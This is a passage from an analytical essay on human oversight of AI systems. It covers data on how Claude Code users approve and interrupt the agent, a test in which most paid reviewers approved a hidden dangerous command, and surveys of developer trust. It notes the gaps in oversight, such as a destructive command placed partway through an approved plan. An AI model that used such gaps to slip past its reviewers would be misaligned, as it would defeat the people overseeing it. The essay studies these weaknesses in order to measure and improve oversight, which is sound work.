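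Biswas and Lin also had to leave out answers that users didn't reply to, including the last answer in many conversations. Some of those users had what they needed, and others had given up. ShareChat adds another distortion because people choose which conversations to publish and may prefer ones in which the chatbot made a strange mistake.

The transcripts also can't show whether users questioned the answers that needed questioning. A rate of 28.7% could mean that they questioned exactly the incorrect answers or that they picked answers at random.

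### Supervising a coding agent

The best public data on how people supervise an agent comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study behind the Digital Watch report mentioned earlier. It divides work in Claude Code into turns, each of which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

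| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% |

The two columns don't follow the same people over time. The data covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who tried the agent, disliked its work and left are missing from the experienced group, which makes that group more trusting even if nobody's attitude changed.

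At that time, new users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so some of the shift in the table may reflect people discovering them. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, new sessions on its individual and team plans now start in auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action.

### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

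| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
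| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes the extra questions on complex tasks as a sign that the agent has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but accepts that the agent may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments. Complex tasks also involve more choices and more systems that need a password, so an agent with no such awareness might still ask more, for reasons unrelated to whether its code works.

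In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered an assistant's questions accepted more of its faulty recommendations, so asking users more questions doesn't guarantee better oversight.

### Learned judgement or complacency

Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Other figures from the company fit this account. Its August announcement reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its permission requests. A developer who reads plans closely and approves routine commands with little scrutiny may be focusing her attention where it does the most good.

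Anthropic's own staff also intervened less as results improved. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. New models also came out during those months, so staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction, even if their own judgement hadn't improved.

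The evidence for complacency comes from a test with 1,053 paid professionals. Partway through a coding session, a research company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue may not be the only cause of the decline, because testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval, and the tests measured attention within one session rather than over months of use. Still, most developers would expect a person who reads a clearly dangerous command to refuse it, so the low overall figure is hard to explain unless many testers weren't reading.

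The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because a change of settings could explain all of it. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, so she has less need to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they let the agent run without approval. If newer users let it run 20% of the time, they will interrupt 5% of turns (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%). If experienced users let it run 40% of the time, they will interrupt 9% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21%), even if they are no better at spotting trouble.

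Longer turns would have a similar effect. If an experienced user's turns last twice as long as a new user's, nine interruptions per 100 turns is a slightly lower hourly rate than the new user's five. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Both accounts may be right about different parts of the job. The plan rejections suggest that users still pay attention to the agent's plans, and the paid test suggests that they barely read individual commands. Focusing on the plan would make sense if dangerous commands always appeared there first, but an agent can choose a destructive command halfway through a reasonable plan.

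### Outcome data that would separate the two

To distinguish learning from complacency, researchers need to know whether the agent was going wrong, both when users stepped in and when they didn't. The table shows three imaginary users, each supervising 1,000 turns, of which 100 go wrong.

| | New user | Experienced user who has learned | Experienced user who is complacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 50 | 90 | 90 |
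| Interrupted when the agent was wrong | 25 | 60 | 15 |
| Interrupted when the agent was right | 25 | 30 | 75 |
| Faulty turns left to run | 75 | 40 | 85 |

The two experienced users interrupt at the same rate, but the complacent one interrupts mostly out of impatience and lets more than twice as many faults through.

A company could fill in this table for real users by having reviewers judge a random sample of turns without knowing which ones the user had interrupted. It would need to compare tasks of similar difficulty and follow the same users over time, so that the comparison still included people who gave up on the agent. Because some failures take weeks to appear, it would also need to track the code for months and count later bug fixes and reversed changes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* already links Claude Code records to productivity measures from GitHub. Interruptions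 could be linked to later faults in a similar way, but the amount of finished work alone wouldn't show which changes were bad.

An experiment would give a clearer answer. With users' consent, a company could occasionally show them a fake dangerous command during real work and compare how often people with 10 and 750 sessions refuse it. Knowing about the test might make users more careful than usual, but that should affect both groups.

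### What people say about reliability

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews in 159 countries. In one question, the interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

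Participants answered in their own words, and Claude sorted the answers into categories. Each person raised 2.3 concerns on average. The unreliability category included invented facts, false citations and the burden of checking. In a separate analysis of the whole interview, 37% of people described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 79% of those had seen it first-hand.

What people say they fear about AI depends on who answers and how the question is worded. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that the most common fear was job loss, at 64%. Active users of Claude see its mistakes regularly, while many in the general public may know AI mainly from the news.

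Developers more closely resemble the people who supervise agents. The programming site Stack Overflow published its latest annual survey on 6 October 2026. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports 30,903 valid responses between 23 June and 5 August. Almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% said they would trust it for important decisions. According to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026), 78.7% said it was important for AI to show its sources when they assess its code or technical answers. The chatbots that Biswas and Lin studied rarely included a link.

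The 2025 and 2026 surveys don't show that trust has collapsed, because their questions differed. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that trust in the accuracy of AI had fallen from 40% to 29%, but that figure is about accuracy in general, not important decisions. Our World in Data notes that the question about use also changed, from AI tools in the "development process" in 2025 to "AI tools or AI agents in your role at work" in 2026. Volunteers answer both surveys, and frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see them.

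### Heavy use of tools people distrust

Distrust hasn't kept most developers from using AI. Only 17.2% of respondents to the 2026 survey used no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. In a survey of 28,945 developers by the software company JetBrains, over half of those who used coding agents at work had used them for more than 60% of their development tasks in the past month, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026).

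A developer could honestly say that she distrusts an agent and still have good reason to use it all day, if she can check its work quickly. Suppose a job takes her 60 minutes by hand, and she can check the agent's attempt in ten. If the agent succeeds half the time and her check finds every fault, trying the agent first takes an average of 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes. Ignoring the time it takes to write the request, the agent saves her time as long as it succeeds more than one time in six.

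Relying on users to check an AI's work only helps if they do it. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work, conducted by SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code. In the survey, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to their project.

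That gap is less alarming than it seems, because "fully" trusting and "always" checking are both strict standards. Nobody should fully trust an agent that fails one time in ten, and a developer who skips the check on a corrected typo doesn't "always" check. In the JetBrains survey, 58% of developers spend more time reviewing AI output, which suggests that distrust leads to extra work. But some of the unchecked code must matter, and neither survey shows how much of it does.

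Surveys and transcripts can also look inconsistent because the surveys count people and the transcripts count answers. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, about 96% of chatbot users said they checked answers at least sometimes, while users in the transcripts questioned 28.7% of answers. If every user questioned 28.7% of answers at random, 97% of users would question at least one of any ten answers. Both figures could therefore be accurate, although questioning is much less evenly spread in real conversations.

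### Where observation and experiment disagree

Experiments and transcripts both suggest that an answer's wording influences users less than the situation does. Warren and colleagues found that confidence labels explained less than 1% of the variation in people's ratings. Biswas and Lin predicted a user's next move slightly better from the type of request and the stage of the conversation (average AUROC 0.592) than from the hedges, links and other features of the answer (0.551), though neither approach was much better than guessing.

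The two studies found effects of different sizes when an answer included a hedge. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people reported searching the web almost 50% more often when an answer began with a first-person hedge. In the chatbot transcripts, hedges raised the ratio of checks to acceptances by only 10%. Much of the difference may come from what each study could measure, since the transcripts don't record users' own web searches.

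The two studies also looked at different kinds of hedges. Kim and colleagues put a plain admission of doubt at the start of half the answers. Biswas and Lin counted any expression of uncertainty anywhere in an answer, and found one in 62% of Grok's. Users who see hedges in most answers may learn to skip them, as the paid testers seem to have done with permission requests.

Claude Code users also get far more practice than the participants in these experiments. They spend an average of 20 hours a week with the agent, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions. A developer who runs her tests after every change may learn within minutes whether a warning was justified, while someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine may never find out that the answer was wrong.
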